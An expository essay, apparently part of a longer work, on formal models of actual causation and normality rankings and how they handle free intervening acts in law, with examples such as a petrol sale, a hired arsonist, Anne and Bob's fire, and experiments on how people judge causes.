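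Causal games also distinguish interventions by their timing. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents choose their decision rules, so they know about it and can adapt. A post-policy intervention comes afterwards, and the agents keep their old rules even if those no longer make sense. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, a firm uses university education as a sign that an applicant works hard. If someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm's hiring rule stays the same. If the firm knows that a lottery allocates university places, it can no longer infer from a degree whether an applicant works hard, and its best rule is to hire everyone.

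This matters for the hirer if the locker has no window. The arsonist then burns the building because he expects the cash to be there. If someone secretly empties the locker after he has chosen his rule, he still burns the building, so the fire does not depend on the cash. But setting the fire is worthwhile for him only if the chance p of finding cash satisfies 10p > 4. If he learns beforehand that the hirer never pays, he stays at home, so the fire does depend on the hirer's known practice of paying.

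For a shop, it can be the other way round. Suppose the buyer must choose between two shops shortly before closing time. If the first shop unexpectedly refuses him, he has no time to reach the second, and there is no fire. If the first shop has announced that it will not sell to him, he goes straight to the second and the building burns. In both cases the second agent chooses freely, and the answer depends on what he knew when he made his plans. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to interventions that only some agents can see, which would cover a case where two arsonists are hired and only one has heard that the locker is empty.

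An agent may also choose at random, and then a counterfactual needs an assumption about what the same agent would have done in other circumstances. Hammond and colleagues propose treating an agent's random choices in different situations as independent. At the earlier rates, a buyer who burned a building after getting petrol would still have had a 1% chance of doing so without it. PN is then 0.99, compared with 0.97 for fixed types of customer, so the fire is slightly more likely to have depended on the sale if the buyer chose at random. PS is 0.30.

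### Does a free choice have to be uncaused?

The case for an outside factor or an override would be stronger if a free choice had to be uncaused. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) defines free will by three conditions, none of which requires this. The agent must act on beliefs and desires in pursuit of goals, must have more than one course of action to choose from, and must control the action, meaning that the agent's intentions make the difference to whether it happens. The third condition requires the act to have a cause. Without the intention, the agent would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances, the agent would have acted the same way.

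For List, a choice can be free even if the agent did not control everything that shaped the intention, and even if others can predict it. List always picks a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and friends can predict this, but it is still a choice. A hired arsonist who always carries out the job can be free in the same way.

The condition about alternatives looks harder to fit into a model with deterministic equations. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Even if a full account of someone's brain leaves only one possible next step, a description in terms of beliefs and options leaves several. Similarly, in the arson model, the equation fixes B given S = 1 and D = 1, but given only S = 1, the buyer may or may not start a fire. On this view, a free choice can be a link in the causal chain from the sale to the fire.

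Not everyone accepts such a definition. In a survey List reports, just under 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if everything is determined. Those who insist on an undetermined will can model one by leaving D without causes. List's conditions also seem to count as free some people whom Hart and Honoré treat as unfree. For example, someone might burn a building because he wrongly believes he owns it. He acts on his beliefs, has alternatives and controls what he does, but he lacks the information that the legal rule requires in addition to free will.

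List mainly asks whether an AI system could meet the conditions, and the same test shows when one could be a free intermediary. Suppose a company gives an AI system control of a building's heating, and the system starts a fire. For List, the system chose freely only if treating it as an agent with goals and options explains what it did clearly better than describing its mechanism does. A thermostat and a simple chess computer fail because a mechanical description explains their behavior just as well. A system could pass if it is so complex that explaining its behavior without treating it as an agent is impractical, even if it is not conscious and acts only when someone prompts it.

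That would not be enough to break the chain under Hart and Honoré's rule, which covers the acts of human beings. There is good reason not to extend the rule casually, because doing so could leave nobody responsible for the fire. List argues that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. If a system had free will without that capacity, the extended rule would clear the company even though the system could not be responsible either.

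### Choosing the variables

All these verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes, as do some verdicts about harm. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this choice is partly subjective. An engineer may say that a traffic accident was caused by the design of the road, and a psychologist may say that it was caused by the driver's recent break-up. Suitable variables can accommodate both answers. But Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest some rules for defending or attacking a model.

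Different variables in a causal model must not stand for logically related events. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot be separate variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false. For the same reason, we cannot add a variable for "the buyer burns the building freely" alongside B. We can instead make freedom part of the value of B, with 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire he sets under threat and 2 for a fire he sets freely. The buyer actually sets the fire freely, so B = 2. If the shop had refused to sell, B would have been 0 and the building would still be standing, so the sale is a cause even though the model records that he acted freely.

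Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest that a lawyer could fairly object to a model if adding more detail kept reversing its verdict. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) proves that such reversals can continue forever. In a model with two unconnected events, C = 1 and E = 1, C is not a cause of E. We can add a variable X, whose actual value is 1, and make E fail to happen if C and X are both 0. The 2005 definition allows us to suppose that X = 0, and E then depends on C, so C becomes a cause. Adding another variable can cancel the effect of X so that C is again not a cause, and we can keep adding such pairs of variables. Every new model preserves all the relations among the old variables.

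Adding variables cannot stop a but-for cause from counting as a cause. In the original seller model, there is no fire without the sale. Any larger model that preserves the relations among the old variables must preserve that one too, so the sale remains a cause even if the shop's lawyer adds variables for the buyer's character and state of mind. The reversals occur in cases with a backup, like the full can in the garage, where an added variable made the sale a cause.

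Halpern does not find the result worrying in practice, because the new variables make something a cause only by taking abnormal values. Suppose a definition ignores worlds less normal than the actual one, and it is always abnormal for a new variable to depart from its equation. Then adding detail can never turn a single event that is not a cause into one. Halpern admits that the second assumption is strong. It would keep the shop's sale from counting as a cause in the garage case, since the sale counts as one only if we consider a world where the buyer has no petrol from the shop and, contrary to the equations, doesn't use his own can. But it would also keep the assassin with a backup from counting as a cause if the first model of the poisoning left the backup out.

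## Ranking worlds by normality: how a deliberate act demotes an earlier cause

Equations alone cannot distinguish the shop's sale from the hirer's payment, or Anne's role when Bob is careless from her role when he is malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore also rank possible worlds by how normal they are. In their model of the petrol fire, Bob's malice lowers Anne's ranking as a cause. She still counts as one, so the effect is weaker than that of the legal rule.

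### How the ranking works

The idea comes from psychology. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it and leave the routine parts alone. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives the example of a commuter who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day gets home at 6:10 because of unusually bad traffic. People say that the traffic, rather than leaving at 5:30, made the commuter late, although leaving at 5:20 would have helped.

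An *extended causal model* is a causal model together with a ranking of worlds by normality. A *world* is an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable, and it may violate the model's equations. We write s ⪰ s′ if world s is at least as normal as world s′. This relation is a partial preorder, which means that every world is at least as normal as itself, and that if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. It is partial because two worlds may be incomparable, with neither at least as normal as the other.

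Halpern and Hitchcock call values of variables *typical* and whole worlds *normal*. A value may be typical because it is frequent, because morality, law or a company's policy requires it, or because it is how an engine or a heart is supposed to work. They get from typical values to normal worlds by a rough guideline:

- If some variables take more typical values in s than in s′, and none takes a less typical value, then s is more normal than s′.
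- If each world has the more typical value of some variable, the two worlds are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them.

They also assume that variables typically obey their equations, so the consequences of typical events are typical too.

The ranking adds a requirement to part (a) of AC2 in the 2005 definition that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world. It also grades the causes that remain. A witness is a *best witness* for a cause if no other witness for the same cause is more normal, and one cause ranks above another if its best witness is more normal.

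In one example, a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no lit match, which is normal. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is less normal than what actually happened, so the match is a cause and the oxygen is not. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking changes and the oxygen becomes a cause.

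*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarises the rule as disallowing worlds less normal than the actual one, but the rule also disallows worlds that are incomparable with it. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a drink, and a bodyguard has already put an antidote in it. The 2005 definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because it lets us suppose that the assassin used the poison. But if poison and antidote are both atypical, the actual world contains the atypical antidote and the witness world contains the atypical poison, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern's 2008 version ranked all worlds on a single scale, which required deciding which of these two was more normal.

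### Anne and Bob in full

Halpern and Hitchcock's model of the petrol fire has six variables, each of which is 0 if the description is false:

- AN = 1 if Anne is negligent
- AS = 1 if Anne spills the petrol
- BC = 1 if Bob is careless, meaning that he does not notice the petrol
- BM = 1 if Bob is malicious
- BT = 1 if Bob throws a cigarette
- F = 1 if there is a fire

There are three equations:

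- AS = AN
- BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS)
- F = min(AS, BT)

Under the middle equation, Bob throws his cigarette if he is careless or malicious, and also if there is no petrol on the ground. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that this last condition is somewhat arbitrary, but it does not affect their analysis.

The ranking comes from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which has degrees. A person may act reasonably, negligently (unaware of a risk they should have noticed), recklessly (aware of the risk), or with intent to cause the harm. Halpern and Hitchcock treat greater fault as less typical. The variables BC (Bob's carelessness), AN (Anne's negligence) and BM (Bob's malice) are all typically 0. Bob's carelessness is the least atypical fault, followed by Anne's negligence and then Bob's malice. So a world whose only fault is Bob's carelessness is more normal than one whose only fault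 is Anne's negligence, which is more normal than one whose only fault is Bob's malice. Halpern and Hitchcock usually avoid comparing different variables in this way, but think that the legal scale justifies it here.

| Bob is | World | AN | AS | BC | BM | BT | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careless | actual world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| careless | best witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
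| careless | best witness for Bob's carelessness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| malicious | actual world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| malicious | best witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| malicious | best witness for Bob's malice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each witness removes one fault from its actual world and adds none, so it is more normal than that world. Anne's negligence is therefore an actual cause of the fire in both versions, and so is Bob's carelessness or malice.

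Only the ranking of the two causes differs between the versions. Bob's witness is the same world in both, one in which Anne's negligence is the only fault. Anne's witness keeps Bob's carelessness or malice. If he was careless, her witness is more normal than his, so her negligence ranks higher as a cause. If he was malicious, her witness is less normal, so his malice ranks higher.

Halpern writes that adding normality makes it possible to capture instances of the legal doctrine of intervening causes. But lawyers conclude that Anne did not cause the malicious fire at all, while the model implies only that we are more inclined to call Bob's malice a cause than her negligence.

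### Why malice cannot remove Anne

Making Bob's malice worse would not stop Anne from being a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock do not discuss this, but it follows from their definitions. Anne stops being a cause only if her witness is no longer at least as normal as the actual world. The witness differs from the actual world only in that Anne is careful instead of negligent, and in what follows from that by the equations. Bob is malicious in both worlds. Since being careful is more typical, the witness is more normal. If Bob had been planning the fire for years, both worlds would be less normal, but their order would not change.

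Supposing that Bob was not malicious does not make Anne's negligence the top-ranked cause again either. Part (b) of the definition rules out any witness that sets BM to 0, because Bob then does not throw the cigarette and there is no fire, even though Anne is still negligent.

Changing the status of Anne's own act can remove her as a cause. If spilling petrol were typical, a world in which she did not spill it would be less normal than the actual one, and her negligence would not be a cause. But the same comparison applies when Bob is careless, so she would not be a cause in that case either. A ranking that follows the guideline therefore cannot make Anne a cause when Bob is careless but not when he is malicious.

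In a different kind of case, a second agent's bad intentions can keep an earlier act from counting as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe two bodyguards who want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only after he knows the antidote is there. The victim lives. To make the antidote a cause of his survival, we have to suppose that the second bodyguard would have added the poison without it. This witness makes him a murderer rather than a fraud, so it is not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause. By contrast, Anne's witness does not require Bob to behave any worse than he did.

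### Keeping only the highest-ranked cause

Rosenberg and Glymour read one version of graded causation in Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) as a stricter rule, under which only the potential causes with the most normal witness count as causes. When a gardener waters her plants and they live, for example, the watering counts as a cause and the sunshine does not, because a world in which she forgets to water them is more normal than one in which the sun does not shine.

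If we apply this rule to the table, Anne is no longer a cause when Bob is malicious, as the lawyers say. But when Bob is careless, Anne is the only cause left, and his carelessness is no longer a cause of the fire he started with his own cigarette. This is a strange result for negligence law, which often holds two careless people liable for the same accident.

A modeller could repair this by treating Bob's carelessness and Anne's negligence as equally atypical, since both may amount to negligence. Both people then count as causes when Bob is careless, and Bob still displaces Anne when he is malicious. This gives the lawyers' verdict in both versions, but by comparing how badly each person behaved. Suppose Anne spilled the petrol because she wanted a fire, and Bob, who had never met her, lit it for reasons of his own. Their faults are equal, so both remain causes, whereas for Hart and Honoré,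 Bob's free and deliberate act would still break the causal chain.

People who act less freely are often less at fault, because duress and mistake reduce both freedom and fault. But in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, the heroin case, ranking causes by fault can give a different result from ranking them by freedom. If the modeller regards supplying heroin as a worse breach of the law than injecting oneself with it, the supplier's act is the higher-ranked cause of the death, and under the strict rule it is the only one. The House of Lords held the opposite, because the man's decision to inject was voluntary and informed.

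### The shop and the hirer

Halpern and Hitchcock do not discuss these two cases, but their definitions apply directly. The equations are S = U, B = S × D and Y = B, as before. To compare worlds as Halpern and Hitchcock do for Anne and Bob, we make D, the second person's disposition to burn the building, an endogenous variable that is typically 0.

A shop that sells petrol is doing what shops normally do, so the sale (S = 1) is typical. The witness for the sale is a world where the shop refuses, the buyer is still disposed to arson and nothing burns. The other variables obey their equations in both worlds, so the only difference in typicality is the shop's unusual refusal. The witness is therefore less normal than the actual world, and the sale is not a cause of the fire.

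Paying someone to commit arson is a crime, so not paying (S = 0) is typical for the hirer. The witness is therefore more normal than the actual world, which makes the payment a cause. The second person's disposition is a cause in both cases, because a world without it is more normal.

So the ranking separates two cases that have the same equations, as most people would want. But the arsonist's freedom doesn't affect the result. The lawful sale would still not count as a cause if someone had forced the buyer at knifepoint to start the fire, or if he had started it by accident. A shop that broke the law by selling the petrol would still count as a cause however freely the buyer acted.

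The verdict that the sale is not a cause also depends on how abnormal the modeller considers the arson. A modeller might treat arson as atypical even when it follows from the equations. The witness is then more normal than the actual world in one respect (no arson) and less normal in another (an odd refusal), so the two worlds are incomparable and the sale is still not a cause. But the guideline lets the modeller rank such worlds if there is a special reason to. If the modeller thinks that refusing a customer is trivially odd compared with burning down a building, the witness is the more normal world and the sale is a cause again.

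The hirer and the arsonist both intend the fire. The legal scale gives no reason to rank either below the other, so they tie for first, and the hirer still counts as a cause even under the strict rule. This result fits the view that the hirer is liable through an unbroken causal chain better than it fits Simester's view that the arsonist's act breaks the chain.

### A chain that ends in a suicide

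Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to explain why causation can seem to weaken along a chain. Their example is the Irish case *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877). As they tell it, someone negligently lit a match on a ship, a cask of rum caught fire, the ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a lot of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court ruled that lighting the match was not a cause of his death in the legally relevant sense. A case named "Regina v." is normally a criminal prosecution, so the widow's claim may be a later addition to the story. Moore uses this type of case to argue that causation itself comes in degrees and weakens along a chain.

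Five of the model's nine variables describe conditions: M = 1 if someone lights the match, R = 1 if there is rum nearby, F = 1 if there is other flammable material near the rum, LI = 1 if Lloyd's insures the ship, and EU = 1 if the executive is mentally unstable. The other four describe what follows:

- RI = min(M, R): the rum ignites
- SD = min(RI, F): the fire destroys the ship
- LL = min(SD, LI): Lloyd's suffers a loss
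- ES = min(LL, EU): the executive kills himself

In the actual world every variable is 1, but the five conditions are typically 0. The witness for the match is a world with no match but with the rum, the flammable material, the insurance and the unstable executive still in place. If any of these were missing, the death would not depend on the match. The loss at Lloyd's has a much more normal witness, because we can set M, R, F and LI to 0 and leave the executive's instability as the only atypical condition. The loss therefore ranks above the match as a cause of the suicide. The match is still a cause, because its witness is more normal than the actual world.

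The last step in this chain is a person's decision to die, but its equation has the same form as the one for the rum catching fire, and the decision does not cause the fading. Part (b) prevents us from setting EU to 0, so the executive is unstable in both witnesses, and his state of mind counts equally against the match and the loss. The match ranks lower because it also needed the rum, the flammable material and the insurance. Causation could fade just as much along a chain of the same length with no decisions in it.

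This result also depends on using the 2005 definition. The 2015 definition does not let us set M, R, F and LI to 0. The only witness it allows for the loss is a world in which an insured ship burns and Lloyd's loses nothing. That world violates the equation for LL, so it is less normal than the actual world if equations typically hold. The loss is then not a cause of the suicide, but the match still is.

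Halpern and Hitchcock connect fading with the philosopher James Woodward's idea of an unstable cause. Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. The runner-up takes a post elsewhere, displacing a third person, who moves to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child who later dies. Lewis accepts that the letter was a cause of the death. Woodward calls such causes unstable, because in slightly different circumstances the letter would not have had this effect.

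Instability and low rank often go together, but they are different. A hirer's connection to the fire is stable if the arsonist is dependable and unstable if the arsonist is impulsive. Both arsonists may choose freely, and both hirers are equally at fault on the legal scale. Woodward's idea can still distinguish the hirers by how reliable their arsonists are.

### Halpern's later rankings

In *Actual Causality*, Halpern combined normality with his 2015 definition and tried several kinds of ranking. Rosenberg and Glymour find that requiring a witness to be at least as normal as the actual world can give the wrong result in a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Her throw is a cause under the 2015 definition because, if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit, the bottle would not have broken. But Billy is a good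 shot. If a world where he throws and misses is too abnormal to be a witness, the cause is the two throws together, not Suzy's alone. Halpern replies that this world does not seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour regard this reply as special pleading.

Another version ranks sets of contexts. The contexts in which the witness holds must together be at least as likely as those in which the cause and its effect both occur. Suppose the shop refuses one customer in 100, one buyer in 1,000 starts a fire, and nobody can start one without the shop's petrol. Among 1,000 customers there are 10 with no sale and no fire, and about one with a sale and a fire. The witness is about ten times as likely, so the sale again counts as a cause, even though the shop nearly always sells.

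Halpern's last proposal, which measures the *change* in normality between the actual world and the witness, comes from an example with two switches and a bulb that lights only if the switches match. A flips the first switch left or right. B sees this and flips the second the same way, because B wants the bulb to light. Halpern thinks that B's action should count as a cause of the light and A's should not. If A had chosen the other side, B would have followed and the bulb would still have lit. To make the light depend on A, we must change A's switch and also hold B's in place against its equation. B is the better cause because making the light depend on B takes a smaller change, to B's switch alone.

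Counting interventions lets a later decision displace an earlier one, but the method doesn't require the later event to be a person's choice. A relay that copied A's switch would get the same score as B. The method also doesn't rank Anne below malicious Bob, because the fire depends directly on both of them and a single intervention on either is enough to change the outcome.

Rosenberg and Glymour object that this method reverses the 2015 definition, since each variable we hold at its actual value now counts against the witness. They add that none of Halpern's versions gives a satisfactory account of the henchman who shoots when his leader does.

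### Who chooses the ranking?

Halpern acknowledges the worry that normality gives the modeller "too much flexibility". Anyone who wants to deny that A caused B can rank the actual world above every witness. Because the original witness rule adds a condition to the definition, a ranking can stop a single event from being a cause but cannot make a single event a cause. (It can make a combination of events a cause, such as Suzy's and Billy's throws, because AC3 no longer excludes the pair once Suzy's throw alone has stopped being a cause.) This limit would not stop the shop's lawyer or Anne's lawyer, who each want to remove a single cause.

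Anne's lawyer could even get the full legal verdict by abandoning the guideline, since the formal definition allows any partial preorder. The lawyer could rank a world where Anne is careful as more normal than one where she is negligent if Bob is careless, and reverse the ranking if Bob is malicious. Anne would then be a cause of the careless fire but not of the malicious one. However, this ranking implies that spilling petrol is the normal thing to do when a malicious person is nearby, which the law of negligence does not support.

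Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, see a more basic problem. They call a variable's typical value its default, and argue that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism, giving the theorist "leeway to hand-write the result she wants". The quotations come from Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, which sets out three objections. Defaults are unclear, because they mix several standards that may conflict. They are psychologically implausible, because the influence of norms on causal judgments may be a bias rather than part of the concept of a cause. And they are unnecessary, because a better choice of variables can serve the same purpose.

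Their example of a better choice involves flowers that die because nobody waters them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have watered them, but people name only the gardener's failure as a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer say that a model should include only possibilities we are willing to take seriously, which excludes the Queen watering the flowers. This rule does not exclude the alternatives to what the shop and Anne did. A shop can refuse a customer, and Anne could easily have been more careful, so both variables belong in the model and both acts remain causes. Without defaults, the lawful sale again has the same status as the hirer's payment.

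Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, agrees that normality rankings are unclear and adds that they predict conflicting intuitions where people's causal judgments are firm. He concludes that no theory of this kind can fully explain what caused what.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can defend or criticise a choice of defaults on rational grounds. A lawyer arguing over whether a defendant caused some harm would have to justify the norms behind the argument. Halpern points out that the law supplies many of these norms. Legislation sets them in criminal law, the terms of an agreement set them in contract law, and the standard in tort law is what a reasonable person would have done. If a seat belt falls short of the legal standard and breaks, a court can treat it as a cause of a death. If it meets the standard and breaks under extreme forces, the court will blame the circumstances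 of the accident.

In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) accept that their account makes actual causation partly subjective. This does not concern them, because the causal model remains the account's "objective core". The normality ranking does not affect which counterfactuals are true, so however the worlds are ranked, there would have been no fire if the shop had not sold the petrol.

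This is a good defence of using rankings, but it does not show that they contain Hart and Honoré's rule. The legal norms that Halpern lists are standards for how people ought to behave. A court can use them to judge malice worse than negligence, but it needs a separate principle to hold that a free act prevents anything before it from counting as a cause. Halpern notes that the law sometimes treats the deliberate malicious acts of third parties as "abnormal" interventions, but in the Anne and Bob model that abnormality changes only how the causes are ranked.

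Fischer accepts Blanchard and Schaffer's criticism of the usual arguments for defaults but points out a difficulty in their alternative, which is to leave out variables for possibilities we don't take seriously. What we take seriously depends on what we think is normal, so this moves unclear judgments about normality into the causal model. Someone who believed that watering the flowers was the Queen's job would leave out the gardener, and it would then be hard to tell whether they disagreed with everyone else about the facts or about the norms.

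In Fischer's main example, a second agent acts between the first agent's action and the harm. In a 2017 report, the European border agency Frontex linked rescue missions near the Libyan coast to an increase in migrants' deaths at sea, arguing that the missions encouraged people to attempt the crossing and allowed smugglers to use more dangerous boats. Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, answered that other factors explained the increase, such as the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. Fischer proposes that both sides put all these variables into one model. They can then argue separately about whether the missions affected the crossings and whether having rescuers at sea is normal.

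Suppose Frontex was right about the effects of the rescue missions. The missions are a cause of the additional deaths if the default is no rescue, but not if the default is rescue, because a world without rescue is then less normal than the actual one. Neither answer depends on whether the smugglers chose their boats freely.

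## Freedom or abnormality: what experiments say people respond to

In a normality ranking, Bob's malice outranks Anne's negligence because it is less typical, not because he chose to start the fire. But a malicious act is usually both free and abnormal, so we can't tell from the Anne and Bob case which feature people respond to. We need cases where an act has only one of the two.

Suppose a farmer buys petrol from a shop and burns the stubble off his own field, as he does every autumn. His act is free but normal. If people respond to freedom, they should call the farmer the cause of the fire and treat the sale as background. If they respond only to abnormality, they have no reason to pick the farmer over the shop, since both did what they usually do and neither broke a rule. Now suppose that Anne spills petrol and a faulty street lamp, instead of Bob, drops a spark into it. The spark is abnormal,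 but nobody chose it. If people respond to abnormality, the faulty lamp should compete with Anne's negligence as a cause, whereas if they respond to freedom, it should not make Anne less of a cause.

Hart and Honoré accepted that both free choice and abnormality matter, so evidence that abnormality matters is not evidence against them. An experiment could show that free choice is redundant only by holding abnormality fixed and finding that freedom makes no difference.

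### Pens, signatures and wires

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports the best-known experiment on norms, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, and builds a theory on it. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. The department lets administrative assistants take them but expects professors to buy their own, although in practice both groups take them. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. People rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

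Both people acted freely, and both did something common. The main difference is that the professor broke a rule. Each participant rated only one of the two statements, so nobody was asked to compare them, yet those who rated the assistant tended to deny that the assistant caused the problem. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that people treat causal claims as competing to some extent. This might explain why someone who ranks Anne below malicious Bob as a cause would deny that she was a cause at all.

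Their explanation builds on Kahneman and Miller's observation that when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to change exceptional events and leave routine ones alone. They add that people combine how often an event happens and whether it follows the rules into a single judgment of how normal it is.

Another possible explanation is that people blame the professor and exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people two stories in which someone or something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one, a patient gets a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs as usual, the doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other, a machine short-circuits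 because a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, though only the black one is supposed to touch it. People rated the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7.

The wires are a clear case of an abnormal event that nobody chose, and people still singled it out. In another of Knobe's experiments, Lauren forgets to oil a machine, which is her job and not Jane's, and the machine breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated Lauren 3.34 as a cause and Jane 0.37. Hart and Honoré's principle about abnormality can explain this difference, but their principle about choice can't, because forgetting is not a deliberate omission. These experiments don't show that freedom has no effect, because none of them compares a free act with an equally abnormal unfree one.

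Hitchcock and Knobe also argue that this way of selecting causes is useful because it directs attention to the best thing to change. It is better to stop the professor from taking pens than to make the assistants go without. That works less well for the shop and the arsonist. The arson is the abnormal event, but a town might prevent more fires, at less cost, by regulating petrol sales than by reforming arsonists. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cause of an accident is whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Hitchcock and Knobe see a resemblance to their view but say their criteria have nothing to do with economic cost. They accept that people's causal judgments will sometimes miss the best intervention.

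### Proximate cause in court

A defendant in an American tort case is liable only if their act was a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning a but-for cause closely enough connected to it. Formalists think courts discover this connection as a fact and then decide who is liable. Legal realists think courts first decide who should pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, propose that people make two different moral judgments. They first judge whether an act was wrong, which affects whether they see it as a cause, and this causal judgment then affects whether they think the agent should be liable.

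One of their examples involves an illegal sale. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a New York shopkeeper had sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. The boy's mother hid it, but he found it six months later, and he and a friend took turns shooting at a paper target on a cellar door. A shot went through a hole in the door and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable, although several people's actions came between the sale and the injury.

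In some court cases, a city was negligent about a dangerous excavation and a third person forced the plaintiff into it. When the third person acted negligently, the court held that the city was still a cause of the injury, but when the push was deliberate, the courts held that it broke the causal chain. The normality account can explain the difference, since a deliberate push is a worse violation than a careless one and so competes more strongly with the city's negligence as a cause.

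But Hart and Honoré would reach the same results, because a deliberate push is a free act as well as a wrong one, and a boy of thirteen may be too young for his act to break the causal chain. Rescue cases, which Knobe and Shapiro also use to test their model, may be more informative. Someone who climbs into the excavation to help an injured person acts deliberately and does nothing wrong, so the freedom and abnormality accounts make different predictions. If the rescuer had a legal duty to help, though, defenders of the freedom account can reply that Hart and Honoré do not count an act done under a legal duty as fully free.

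### Evidence that choice matters

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of events with bad outcomes, such as a forest fire. People judged voluntary acts to be better explanations than physical causes. Measures of how much each event changed the probability of the outcome generally did not predict this preference. The preference depended on how far people thought society could control each kind of cause, which fits Hitchcock and Knobe's idea that people look for something to change.

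*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) found that when every event in a chain is physical, people tend to prefer the most recent one as the explanation. When the earlier event is a human act, they trace the outcome back through the physical event to the person. So if a faulty lamp ignites petrol that someone has poured out, we would expect people to trace the fire to that person rather than to the lamp. A second experiment found that these preferences depend partly on whether people think a cause was sufficient for the outcome.

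In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the events in sequences that led to harm. People rated intentional acts higher for both causation and blame than unintentional acts or physical events. The comparison between intentional and unintentional acts is closer to the contrast between malicious and careless Bob. But an intentional harm is normally a worse norm violation than an accidental one, so the comparison changes abnormality along with choice.

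These results support the idea that people trace a harm back until they reach a deliberate act. Hart and Honoré's rule also requires them to stop there, and the evidence for that is less favourable. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) reports McClure and colleagues' findings on "opportunity chains", in which an earlier event makes a later one possible. People choose the later event as the cause when the two events are physical, but choose both when they are human acts. The seller case is an opportunity chain with two human acts, and the rule requires people to name only the buyer.

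### When the earlier agent breaks a rule

Reuter and colleagues begin with a story much like Anne and Bob's, in which Mary accidentally spills petrol at a filling station and John ignores the smoking ban and throws down a cigarette. Their experiment uses a simpler case. Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and if both are logged in to its central computer, the computer sends an empty email to an address that does not exist. Nobody knows that this will happen. Each of 1,283 people read one version of the story and was asked who caused the outcome, with the options Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

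When the two women logged in at the same time and no rule forbade it, 81.5% of people chose both. When one logged in half an hour after the other, 43.9% chose the later one and 39.5% chose both. The acts were equally free and permissible, so neither freedom nor rule-breaking explains why some people chose the later woman.

In other versions, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning. When both logged in at nine o'clock, about 80% of people named Zoe alone. When Zoe broke the rule at nine and Alice logged in, as she was allowed to, at half past, 62.7% still named Zoe and only 14.7% named Alice. So a later act that was deliberate and permitted did little to stop people from naming the person who had broken a rule earlier.

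This looks like good evidence that people respond to abnormality rather than freedom, but it does not directly test Hart and Honoré's rule. Neither woman knew what would happen, so Alice's act was not informed. The two acts were also independent, whereas an arsonist exploits a situation that someone else has created.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the normality account. When the two women logged in together and neither broke a rule, Reuter and colleagues changed the outcome from an empty email to the loss of important customer messages. The proportion of participants who said that neither woman caused it rose from 11.1% to 43.2%, although both acts were as normal as before. Blame doesn't explain the change either, because a separate group rated both women close to zero on a scale from very blameworthy to very praiseworthy.

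### Is a free choice just a weak link?

Free choice might matter to people only because they see free agents as unpredictable. If a shop sells petrol to a stranger who then starts a fire, the link between the sale and the fire is fragile, since many small changes in his circumstances or mood would have prevented the fire. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite work by Grinfeld and colleagues (2020) showing that causal judgments depend on *robustness*, the stability of the chain between an agent's act and the outcome. This idea is close to Woodward's distinction between stable and unstable causes.

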